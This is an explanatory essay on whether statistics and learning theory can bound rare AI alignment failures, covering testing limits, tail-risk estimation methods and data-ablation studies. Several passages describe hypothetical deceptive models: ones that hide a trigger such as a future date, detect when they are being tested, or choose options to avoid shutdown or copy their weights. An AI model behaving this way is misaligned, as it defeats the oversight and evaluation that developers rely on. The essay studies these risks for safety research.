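# Whether learning theory could certify models against rare alignment failures that testing misses

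## What certifying a model against rare alignment failures would mean

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how systems learn from examples and how well they then perform on new ones. Developers test large artificial intelligence (AI) models before release, but tests reveal only failures common enough to occur during testing. Some AI safety researchers hope that learning theory could give assurance about rarer failures.

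The models are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network's outputs fit a body of data. To make a language model honest or harmless, developers train it further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers, or on feedback that follows a set of written principles. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observe in *You Are What You Eat* that these methods all work by changing the data the model learns from. Developers therefore shape the model's conduct indirectly, by choosing data, training, testing the result and choosing again. Machines can now choose the data too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers 1,601 methods that automated researchers tried against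 failures such as hallucination, social bias and privacy violation. For any given failure, methods that trained on more data did not tend to work better.

### Terms

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the problem of making an AI system try to do what a human wants. An alignment failure occurs when a model pursues something its developers did not intend. For example, a model that can add but reports a more pleasing total than the correct one has an alignment failure, while a model that gets the total wrong because it cannot add only lacks ability. By this standard, hallucination, the invention of facts, may not belong on the list above, since a model may invent a fact simply because it does not know the true one.

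Misgeneralisation occurs when a model does well on its training data but follows an unintended rule on other inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a cow detector whose training and test pictures all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may have learned to look for grass, in which case it will miss a cow standing on sand. Misgeneralisation is an alignment failure when the unintended rule concerns a goal, so that the model keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them for the wrong end. The cow detector's error is not an alignment failure, because the detector has no goal.

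How well a model can be expected to generalise depends largely on where its new inputs come from. A distribution specifies which inputs can occur and how often. In-distribution generalisation is success on fresh samples from the process that produced the training data, while out-of-distribution generalisation is success on samples from anywhere else. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-founder of the research nonprofit Timaeus, explains this usual distinction in *Embryology of AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He sees no general reason to expect out-of-distribution generalisation, since those samples could be anything. A difference between the inputs a model receives in training or testing and those it receives in use is called distribution shift.

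An evaluation runs a finished model on chosen inputs and scores the outputs. In a data ablation, researchers remove, add or reweight part of the training data, retrain the model, and see what changes. Either kind of result can go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the idea to older safety-critical industries, from which researchers on advanced AI borrowed it.

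### The five parts of a certificate

A certificate here means a justified statement that a failure rate is below a given number, with stated confidence and assumptions. Learning theory has a standard form for such statements, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A learner sees random examples from a fixed distribution and must find a rule whose expected loss on that distribution is within a margin ε of the best available. It must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that the guarantee holds only for the chosen loss and distribution, and that a low loss may not be what anyone wanted.

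A certificate against alignment failures must therefore specify a recognisable failure event, an input distribution, a threshold, a confidence level and its assumptions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) provides all five for a modest case. It certifies a "judge", a language model that labels another model's output as safe or unsafe.

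| Part | In the certificate of Lamb and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Failure event | The judge's label differs from the true label |
| Input distribution | Prompts from a fixed source, with the answers one fixed model gives to them |
| Threshold | An upper limit on the judge's error rate, computed from its errors on a sample and the length of the code that describes its fine-tuning |
| Confidence | 95% |
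| Assumptions | Independent samples from the distribution of later use; a coding scheme fixed without sight of the sample; nothing about the monitored model or its prompts changes |

If the monitored model gets new weights or a new system prompt that alters its answers, its certificate no longer applies and a new one would have to be computed.

The failure event is easy to state here because the method assumes a correct label. Alignment failures are harder to define because the same action can be harmless or deceptive. An agent that deletes a log file, for example, may be tidying up or hiding something. Researchers often score a proxy instead. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a dataset whether training on it would make a model more deceptive, more sycophantic and so on. They counted a failure each time the model picked the one bad option in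 a multiple-choice question. When they removed suspect examples from real training data, the models picked the bad option less often in most cases, but an audit of open-ended behaviour showed little benefit. A certificate for the multiple-choice failure event would not have covered that open-ended behaviour.

A failure rate is also meaningful only for a specified distribution of inputs. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its failure rate may be close to zero on this year's inputs but could be close to one on inputs from 2032. The rate also depends on how much weight the distribution gives to each kind of input. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare two self-driving models, one of which is slightly better at imitating people on wide roads but much worse at handling rare hazards. Averaged over ordinary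 driving, the more dangerous model gets the better score. They propose giving the hazards their own distribution and pass mark, but add that every guarantee they prove still holds only relative to the chosen set of requirements.

The maximum failure rate allowed for certification has to depend on the stakes and the volume of use. At one failure per million requests, a service that handles a hundred million requests a day would still fail about a hundred times a day.

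The confidence level is the easiest part to misread. In the certificate of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, a bad model, meaning one that violates too many requirements, passes the test with probability at most δ. They note that this is not the probability that a passing model is bad. Suppose a developer submits a thousand bad models and no good ones, with δ at 5%. On average, up to fifty may pass, and all of them are bad. The guarantee also holds only if the model was final before the test began. A developer who uses the results to choose or repair a model needs a fresh evaluation, or an analysis that accounts for that use.

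### Two failure rates

"The model fails one time in a hundred" can mean two different things. The failure rate over inputs is the probability that one given trained model fails on an input from a stated distribution. The failure rate over training runs is the probability that a training procedure, run afresh with new random choices, yields a model with the flaw. Take two imaginary training recipes:

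| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that yield a flawed model | 1 in 100 | All |
| Inputs on which a flawed model fails | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |
| Average over runs and inputs | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The averages are the same, but the practical situations are very different. A flawed model from recipe A has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test on twenty random inputs, so the developer will almost certainly catch it and can discard it and train another. A model from recipe B passes the same test about nine times in ten, and training another doesn't help because the next one has the flaw too.

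A certificate for a model already in use concerns how often it fails across inputs. Lamb and colleagues bound a rate of this kind. Their 95% is a separate probability, which refers to chance in drawing the sample. Other claims concern what training tends to produce. Chen and colleagues ask whether a given dataset will give a given model a bad habit. Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of learning in models where many parameter settings compute the same function, predicts which kinds of solution learning favours. Deriving a failure rate over inputs from such a prediction also requires knowing how often each kind of solution fails, and on which inputs.

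### The argument in premises

The case for looking to learning theory runs as follows.

1. Models that behave alike in tests can compute their answers differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue this for networks with equivalent performance on their training data, and add that such networks can then generalise differently.
2. Tests and ablations sample a finite part of behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call standard testing and evaluation insufficient for assurance about widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. The point carries over to ablations, because researchers judge the retrained models by tests as well.
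3. Serious harm may sit in the unsampled part. Hilton warns of catastrophic behaviour too rare for random sampling to detect, which can become much more likely under distribution shift.
4. Training data determines structure, and structure determines generalisation. "Structure" here means the algorithms and representations that a trained network uses to compute its outputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues build their paper on this chain, and Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, presents it as the starting point for work on both interpretability and alignment.
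5. So a theory of that chain might bound what sampling cannot. This is the hope under examination. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call for statistical foundations that would carry alignment beyond evaluation, but they prove no bound on any failure rate.

The claim that models that behave alike can differ inside rests on underspecification, which means that several solutions fit the same data equally well. Pictures of cows on grass fit both the rule "find the cow" and the rule "find the grass", and a million more pictures of the same sort would still fit both. In *Embryology of AI*, the host, Nathan Labenz, recalls research that found something similar in real networks trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Some networks reach the right answers by a trigonometric method and others by a different one that he calls the pizza-slice algorithm. He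 allows that the difference may not matter for clock arithmetic. It would matter if one method failed in a situation that the tests left out.

*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* distinguishes two ways in which models that look the same in training can differ. Two models can have the same loss but err on different inputs, because the loss is an average. Two models can also give identical answers throughout the training distribution and still behave differently in deployment. Hoogland's example is a model that only pretends to be aligned and answers as an aligned one would until it stops pretending. A more detailed score on the same inputs would help only with the first problem. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that training may settle on a simpler solution that fits the data slightly worse, even when the intended behaviour fits best.

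"Determines" in the fourth premise is too strong, taken literally. If data alone fixed a model's structure, every run on the same data would give the same structure, and the failure rate over training runs could only be zero or one. In his talk, Hoogland defends the premise more moderately, saying that the same architecture trained on different data gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often end up with very similar representations. He still requires an expressive enough architecture and a properly initialised optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. On this reading, data is the strongest of several influences on structure, and a theory would have to be probabilistic.

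There is some evidence that failures can be predicted from the data before training. Chen and colleagues' best forecaster takes a dataset and a few facts about the model and the failure, and estimates whether training will make that failure more common. Given one case where the failure became more common and one where it did not, the forecaster ranks the two correctly about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and it does so for models stronger than any it learned from. This supports a link from data to behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about rare failures, because a failure counted only if it became significantly more frequent across 200 questions, each put to the model twenty times. The method also uses no theory of structure and gives no bound.

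The last step is the weakest. Even if structure does settle how a model generalises, it does not follow that anyone can work out the consequence precisely enough to write down a threshold, and the argument supplies neither a recognisable failure event nor a distribution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment requires understanding the chain, which does not imply that understanding it would guarantee alignment. They reject the view that trial and error will be enough, but concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may quite plausibly be out of reach. Researchers who promote singular learning theory for this purpose also accept that progress in it would not guarantee safety on its own, and that other parts of safety work would have to address more of the risk.

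## How rare a failure testing can bound

A test in which nothing goes wrong still limits how often a model can fail. Suppose a developer draws n inputs independently from a stated distribution, runs the model on each, and finds no failure. If the failure rate over inputs is p, the model had a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing every test. For a high p this chance is tiny, so the developer can rule out every p that would have made the clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate left over satisfies

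(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n failure-free tests, a developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If one of the n tests fails, the limit at 95% confidence rises to about 4.7/n.

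| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions every day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, which would mean a million failures a day at a billion queries. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need to test as many queries as the service handles in three days.

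A developer could collect that much evidence by releasing the model and monitoring it, which is reasonable for failures that people can notice and tolerate. This doesn't work for catastrophic failures, because a catastrophe would already have happened by the time the developer observed one.

The rule also assumes that someone recognises every failure. At these volumes the judge has to be another model, which makes mistakes. If the judge misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would flag about 3,000 in a test of 3 million, and people would have to check all of them before calling the test clean.

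### Precedents in software reliability

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A common target for flight-critical systems is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on ten thousand computers running in parallel.

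Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing could not establish such rates. They also examined two alternatives. One was to extrapolate from the record of faults found and repaired during development, but this also required too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on the output. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million runs. But Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low rates, and experiments had already given reason to doubt that separately written programs fail independently.

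In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly showed that if an observer starts with no strong opinion about a program and then sees it run for some period without failure, the observer should give it only about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. They accepted that combining test results with prior confidence from other sources would help, but not enough to demonstrate the low failure rates that the most critical systems required.

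### Inputs that the test leaves out

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only on the distribution that supplied the test inputs. But if no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the failure rate in testing. For example, if k is 1,000, a bound of one in a billion in testing gives a bound of one in a million in use. If some inputs occur in use but could never have occurred in testing, there is no such k and the test gives no bound on the failure rate in use.

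Hilton describes a model that does not fail until 2032. Three billion tests without a failure on this year's inputs would put no limit on its failure rate in 2032.

A developer could test the model on inputs that appear to come from 2032, but Hilton points out that these may be hard to fake. The developer can change the dates on newspaper articles, but an intelligent model may detect other details that do not fit and infer that it is being tested. In an extreme case, a model misbehaves only on inputs whose cryptographic hash begins with a long string of zeros. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is quick to compute and very hard to reverse, so nobody may be able to find such an input in advance, even if they know exactly what the trigger is.

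Hilton proposes widening the distribution of inputs instead of searching for one convincing input. The developer does not know who will be president in 2032, but can fill in the name and other details at random. Some combination of these details may convince the model. Such combinations would be extremely rare, so the developer would need a way to estimate failure rates far too small to measure by direct sampling.

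But randomising details would not reveal the intentions of a model that knows it will one day meet a particular input which its testers do not know about or cannot construct. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes this case. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Hilton works. ARC also mentions a model that needs no trigger. It could misbehave at random with a small constant probability, low enough to escape notice in training but high enough to matter over a long deployment. In this case the test inputs can match the real ones perfectly, and the only obstacle is the number of tests.

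### Forecasting from the worst test results

The rule of three uses only the fact that each test passed, but tests can provide more information. A language model's output is partly random, so each query has some probability of producing a bad answer, even if no bad answer appears in the test. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability. If the bad answer is one particular sentence, they can compute the probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of that sentence. Otherwise they estimate it by asking the same query many times and counting the bad answers.

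Their forecast then works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score against the score itself.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line until the share falls to 1/n. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of n queries in deployment.

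The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the upper tail is close to a straight line on this plot.

The forecast risk can grow quickly as the number of queries increases. In a made-up example, the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the fitted line adds 0.5 to the score for every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is then about 0.6%, and for the worst of ten million about 15%.

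Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic's Claude models of 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten.

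Jones and colleagues also tried the method on something closer to alignment failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would gain it power, keep it running, or move its own weights elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, and forecast how likely the model would be to choose that option under the worst prompt. The average error was 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The researchers caution that such answers might not reflect open-ended behaviour.

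This kind of forecast has no confidence level, so it is not yet a certificate in the sense of the previous section. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. They also assume throughout that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and none of their deployments was more than a thousand times larger than the test.

Anthropic's summary of this work for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. Such extrapolation can miss abrupt changes. In summer, for example, many lakes have a layer in which the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken above that layer would not reveal it.

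### When the forecasts fall short

Later work examined which way these forecasts go wrong. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), they lean towards over-prediction in the typical case, which is the safer direction. They can still fall short when the test set misses a rare type of failure that deployment contains. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of the forecast into parts:

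forecast − actual worst score ≈ noise + curvature − missing types.

The noise term comes from random sampling. The method treats the highest of M test scores as a one-in-(M + 1) event, but on the plot's logarithmic scale, the highest score in a random sample is on average rarer than that. Scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they do, and the forecast is usually too high. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, in which only 34% of forecasts of the worst query were too low.

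The curvature term depends on the model. If the tail of its scores bends away from the straight line, the forecast will be too high or too low, depending on the direction of the bend. The last term appears when deployment contains a rare type of input that the test happened to miss. The line is then fitted only to scores from common types of input, while the worst score in deployment comes from the rare type.

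Schwarzer and Niekum then checked the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, they fitted the line on 250 prompts and forecast the highest risk among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this case to illustrate a large error, but it required extrapolating only about eightfold.

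The tendency to over-predict is therefore not a safety margin, because it comes from sampling noise, and a bend in the tail or a missing type of input can outweigh it. Better statistics will not solve this either. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only common inputs can predict the rare scores.

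They propose changing the model instead. During training they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. To stop the model from becoming predictable by becoming worse, their main method discards any adjustment that would raise a risk score.

They tried this in a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of about three.

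Training against a measurement can also make it unreliable, because the model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covered only the first piece of text in a reply, so a trained model might have leaked the password later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a four-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. But their training requires many scored inputs of the relevant kinds, which a developer would not have for a type of failure nobody has thought of.

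Distribution shift, the difference between test inputs and real ones, adds another source of error. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, the worst cases from two input distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even when the distributions are arbitrarily close by two standard measures. Showing that test inputs resemble real inputs on average therefore does not show that the rare inputs match.

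### Using a less safe version of the model

Jones and colleagues' forecasts require an elicitation probability for each query. In most of their misuse experiments, they used the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same harmful instructions in many other words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the probability of any harmful answer, as classified by a judge model.

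The researchers first showed that testing one answer per request misses many failures. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the training). Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

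Asking every question 10,000 times is expensive, so they turned to importance sampling. The idea is to sample from a different model in which the failure is common, and then correct for the difference. If x is an answer, the estimate is the average, over answers from the unsafe model, of

P(x under the original model) ÷ P(x under the unsafe model), if x is harmful, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the unsafe model gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten, while the original gives it one time in 100,000. The answer appears in about a tenth of the unsafe model's samples, and each appearance counts as 1/10,000, the ratio of the two rates. The average is 1/100,000, which is the original model's rate.

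Angell and colleagues made the unsafe model by steering. They averaged the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then added the difference to the activations while the model wrote its answer. A model too different from the original would produce harmful answers that the original never gives, so they blended the two models' predictions or switched to the original after the first few words. They searched for the settings that gave the most stable estimates.

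The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 directly sampled answers would contain no failure about 95% of the time.

The comparison cannot check probabilities much below one in 10,000, because the direct estimates used 10,000 answers per question. Angell and colleagues also estimate far lower probabilities, such as a 5 in a trillion chance that the model Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. When that request was reworded, with no attempt at a jailbreak, the probability was 1.5 in a thousand. Even if the smaller number is right, it is little help in predicting how the model will respond to people who phrase the request differently.

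Importance sampling is unbiased in theory, meaning its estimates are right on average, but in practice it depends on an unsafe model that fails in the same ways as the original. If steering does not make one of the original's failures more common, the samples will probably contain no example of it, and the estimate will be too low without any warning. For example, we have no particular reason to expect that steering towards compliance with harmful requests will reveal a failure triggered by a date. Angell and colleagues also note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that the judge fails to detect.

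Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimated how often a model complies with a harmful request by extrapolating from a series of less safe models. They used Qwen 3 4B and an unsafe version of it with the tendency to refuse removed. At each step of writing, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit. Pernice and Aranguri mixed the two models' logits in proportions set by a number α, where α = 0 is the unsafe model and α = 1 is the original. They measured the compliance rate at values of α where compliance was still easy to observe. Once the rate was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, so they extended the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

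They tested this method, logit path extrapolation, on requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. That comparison measures how well the method separates more dangerous requests from less dangerous ones. This is easier than accurately estimating how often the model complies with each request, which a certificate requires.

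Pernice and Aranguri also report that their method clearly beat importance sampling. But their version of importance sampling drew directly from the unsafe model, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues used, so the comparison does not show which approach is better at its best. They acknowledge that they observed the straight line in their own tests and that it may not hold elsewhere. It would fail for a behaviour that switches off abruptly somewhere between the two models. The method also needs a second model in which the failure is common, which nobody can build for a failure they have not thought of.

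### Estimates from the model's internals

ARC wants to estimate the probability of failure without having to find one. It reasons that a model's internal structure may show that a failure is possible even when nobody can produce an input that causes it. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

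The weak point is the assumption that the features are independent. If the 20 features always became active together, the probability would be one in a hundred. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to voting programs. ARC describes a related flaw in methods that work through a network one layer at a time. For example, a network might compute the same complicated yes-or-no function of its input twice and check whether the answers agree. They always do, but a method that no longer tracks how the first answer was computed will treat the two as separate coin flips and estimate that they agree half the time.

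Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random pieces of computer code. A model "failed" when it ranked one particular token highest as its next output. They chose tokens that ranked highest between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method then estimated these rates using at most about 65,000 runs, too few to see most of these events even once.

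Their best method based on internals, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the activations just before the network's final step. It splits each recorded set of activations into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every part with every remainder, which turns 65,000 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. A sorting trick reduces the computation this takes. The estimate is accurate if the two parts vary independently.

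Importance sampling did better than this method, and both did better than direct sampling. ARC had hoped this method would do better than importance sampling. Hilton says the group still has theoretical reasons to think methods using internals should eventually do better. Wu and Hilton also argue for pursuing these methods because training against an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them.

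The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same small models and found that importance sampling often estimates exactly zero for the rarest events, because its search finds no input that produces them. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know these probabilities in a real application. They also found that quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate rare events, which they attribute mainly to its assumption of independence.

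The paper's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be broken into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. The method starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method makes the varied copies with a fitted model of what activations normally look like, and it assumes that this model holds in the tail, which may be wrong.

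ARC has moved to simpler networks and more theory. In October 2025 Hilton described a method for estimating the probability that all the output units of a one-layer network are active at once, given normally distributed random inputs. He reported a proof that the method's accuracy improves with computation at least as fast as sampling's does. The group also believed it was close to a similar result for the average output of deeper networks, but only for untrained networks with random weights. Trained networks contain much more structure, which a method of this kind would have to find. ARC's broader conjecture is that for anything sampling can estimate, some method that reasons from structure can estimate it at least as well, provided that someone points out the relevant structure, which may be most of the difficulty in the case of a hidden trigger.

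### Is it true that evaluations cannot bound rare failures?

If the test inputs come from the same distribution as the real ones and someone can recognise failures, n tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n, which is enough for many products. The claim that testing misses rare failures is therefore too strong as it stands.

Below that level, the claim is correct about any method that uses only a model's answers to randomly drawn inputs. Suppose one model never fails, and a copy behaves identically except on a set of inputs with total probability 1/(10n), where it always fails. About nine times in ten, a test of n random inputs includes nothing from that set, so the two models give identical results. Any procedure that used those results to certify a failure rate below 1/(100n) for the first model would wrongly certify the copy too.

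To bound a failure rate lower than testing alone can, a developer has to assume some link between behaviour in the rare cases and behaviour that is easier to observe. Researchers have checked such assumptions only where it was practical to establish the true failure rate.

| Method | Main assumption | Largest check against direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the worst query (Jones and colleagues) | The highest scores follow a straight line, and test queries come from the deployment distribution | 90,000 queries |
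| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The unsafe model often fails in the ways the original does | 10,000 answers per query |
| Logit path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | The logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line between the two models | 100,000 answers per query |
| Quadratic logit decomposition (Wu and Hilton) | Two parts of the activations vary independently | About 4.3 billion inputs, on models of up to four layers |

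Disagreement about whether testing is adequate is mostly about whether these assumptions hold beyond the range tested. Jones and colleagues hope that for many kinds of risk, past queries will be representative of future ones, though they accept that adversaries adapt. This is most plausible for failures that differ from normal behaviour only by degree, such as occasional compliance with a harmful request, and least plausible for a model that is deliberately hiding something, because it would try to keep its ordinary behaviour from revealing that.

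ARC's partial answer is that a deceptive model will sometimes misjudge whether it is in a test, so it should behave catastrophically more often than a harmless model, even if both rates are minute. Even an inaccurate estimate would then be enough, as long as it distinguished the two rates. The argument fails if the deceptive model knows of catastrophic actions that the judge cannot recognise, and ARC says it does not yet know how to build a judge good enough to rule that out.

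## What retraining on altered data can and cannot show

Tests on a finished model show how it behaves, but not which part of its training data made it behave that way. A data ablation can help to find out, and usually goes like this:

1. Choose a change to the data, such as removing every document about AI.
2. Train one model on the original data and another on the altered data, keeping the network's design, the amount of data and the training settings the same.
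3. If the budget allows, repeat both runs with new random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples.
4. Put the same test questions to all the models and score the answers.
5. Compare the average scores.

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks also use "ablation" to mean switching off part of a trained network, such as one component or one pattern of activations, to see what changes. This requires no retraining and shows what that part does in one particular model, whereas a data ablation shows how a body of data affects the models that training produces.

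If m is the score that the researchers chose, such as the share of questions that get a misaligned answer, a data ablation estimates

effect = average m after training on the altered data − average m after training on the original data,

where each average is over the random choices made in training. The result covers only behaviours that someone decided to score. And because it is an average, it cannot distinguish a flaw that badly affects one model in a hundred from one that slightly affects them all.

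### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is one of the best examples of trial and error. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text. That text includes many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. The researchers suspected that a model trained on these descriptions would behave like the AI systems in them once it was told that it was an AI assistant.

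They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic documents describing AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned option and one misaligned option that offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The researchers had written synthetic documents about similar scenarios for about two thirds of the questions. They wrote none for the rest, to see whether the effect would extend to them.

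| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit spread to questions without matching documents. It also lasted through further training on conversations and preferences. When then given a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The first model's average score on seven tests of ability was a few percentage points lower.

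A developer may not need to repeat all of pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time after further training, compared with 13.2% when the examples appeared throughout.

The main weakness is that the researchers trained each model only once. A run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, and they could not afford repeats. The error bars reflect eight ways of presenting the questions, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

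The largest effect, a drop from 45% to 9%, is probably safe from this objection. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4s. Chance alone could plausibly produce the drop only if s were at least around 13 percentage points. The rise from 45% to 51% is much less secure, because chance could explain it if s were about 2 points.

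Variation of that size does occur. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment that trained two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a small task. With the noise from the finite test set removed, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Because this was a different kind of training on a different task, we can't infer s for the pretraining experiment from these figures. But they show that variation between runs can differ tenfold between similar models, so researchers have to measure it.

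The questions were also simple choices between two actions. Tice and colleagues say that more realistic tests would require long documents, tools and extended tasks, which their models were too weak to handle.

### How many retrainings a failure rate requires

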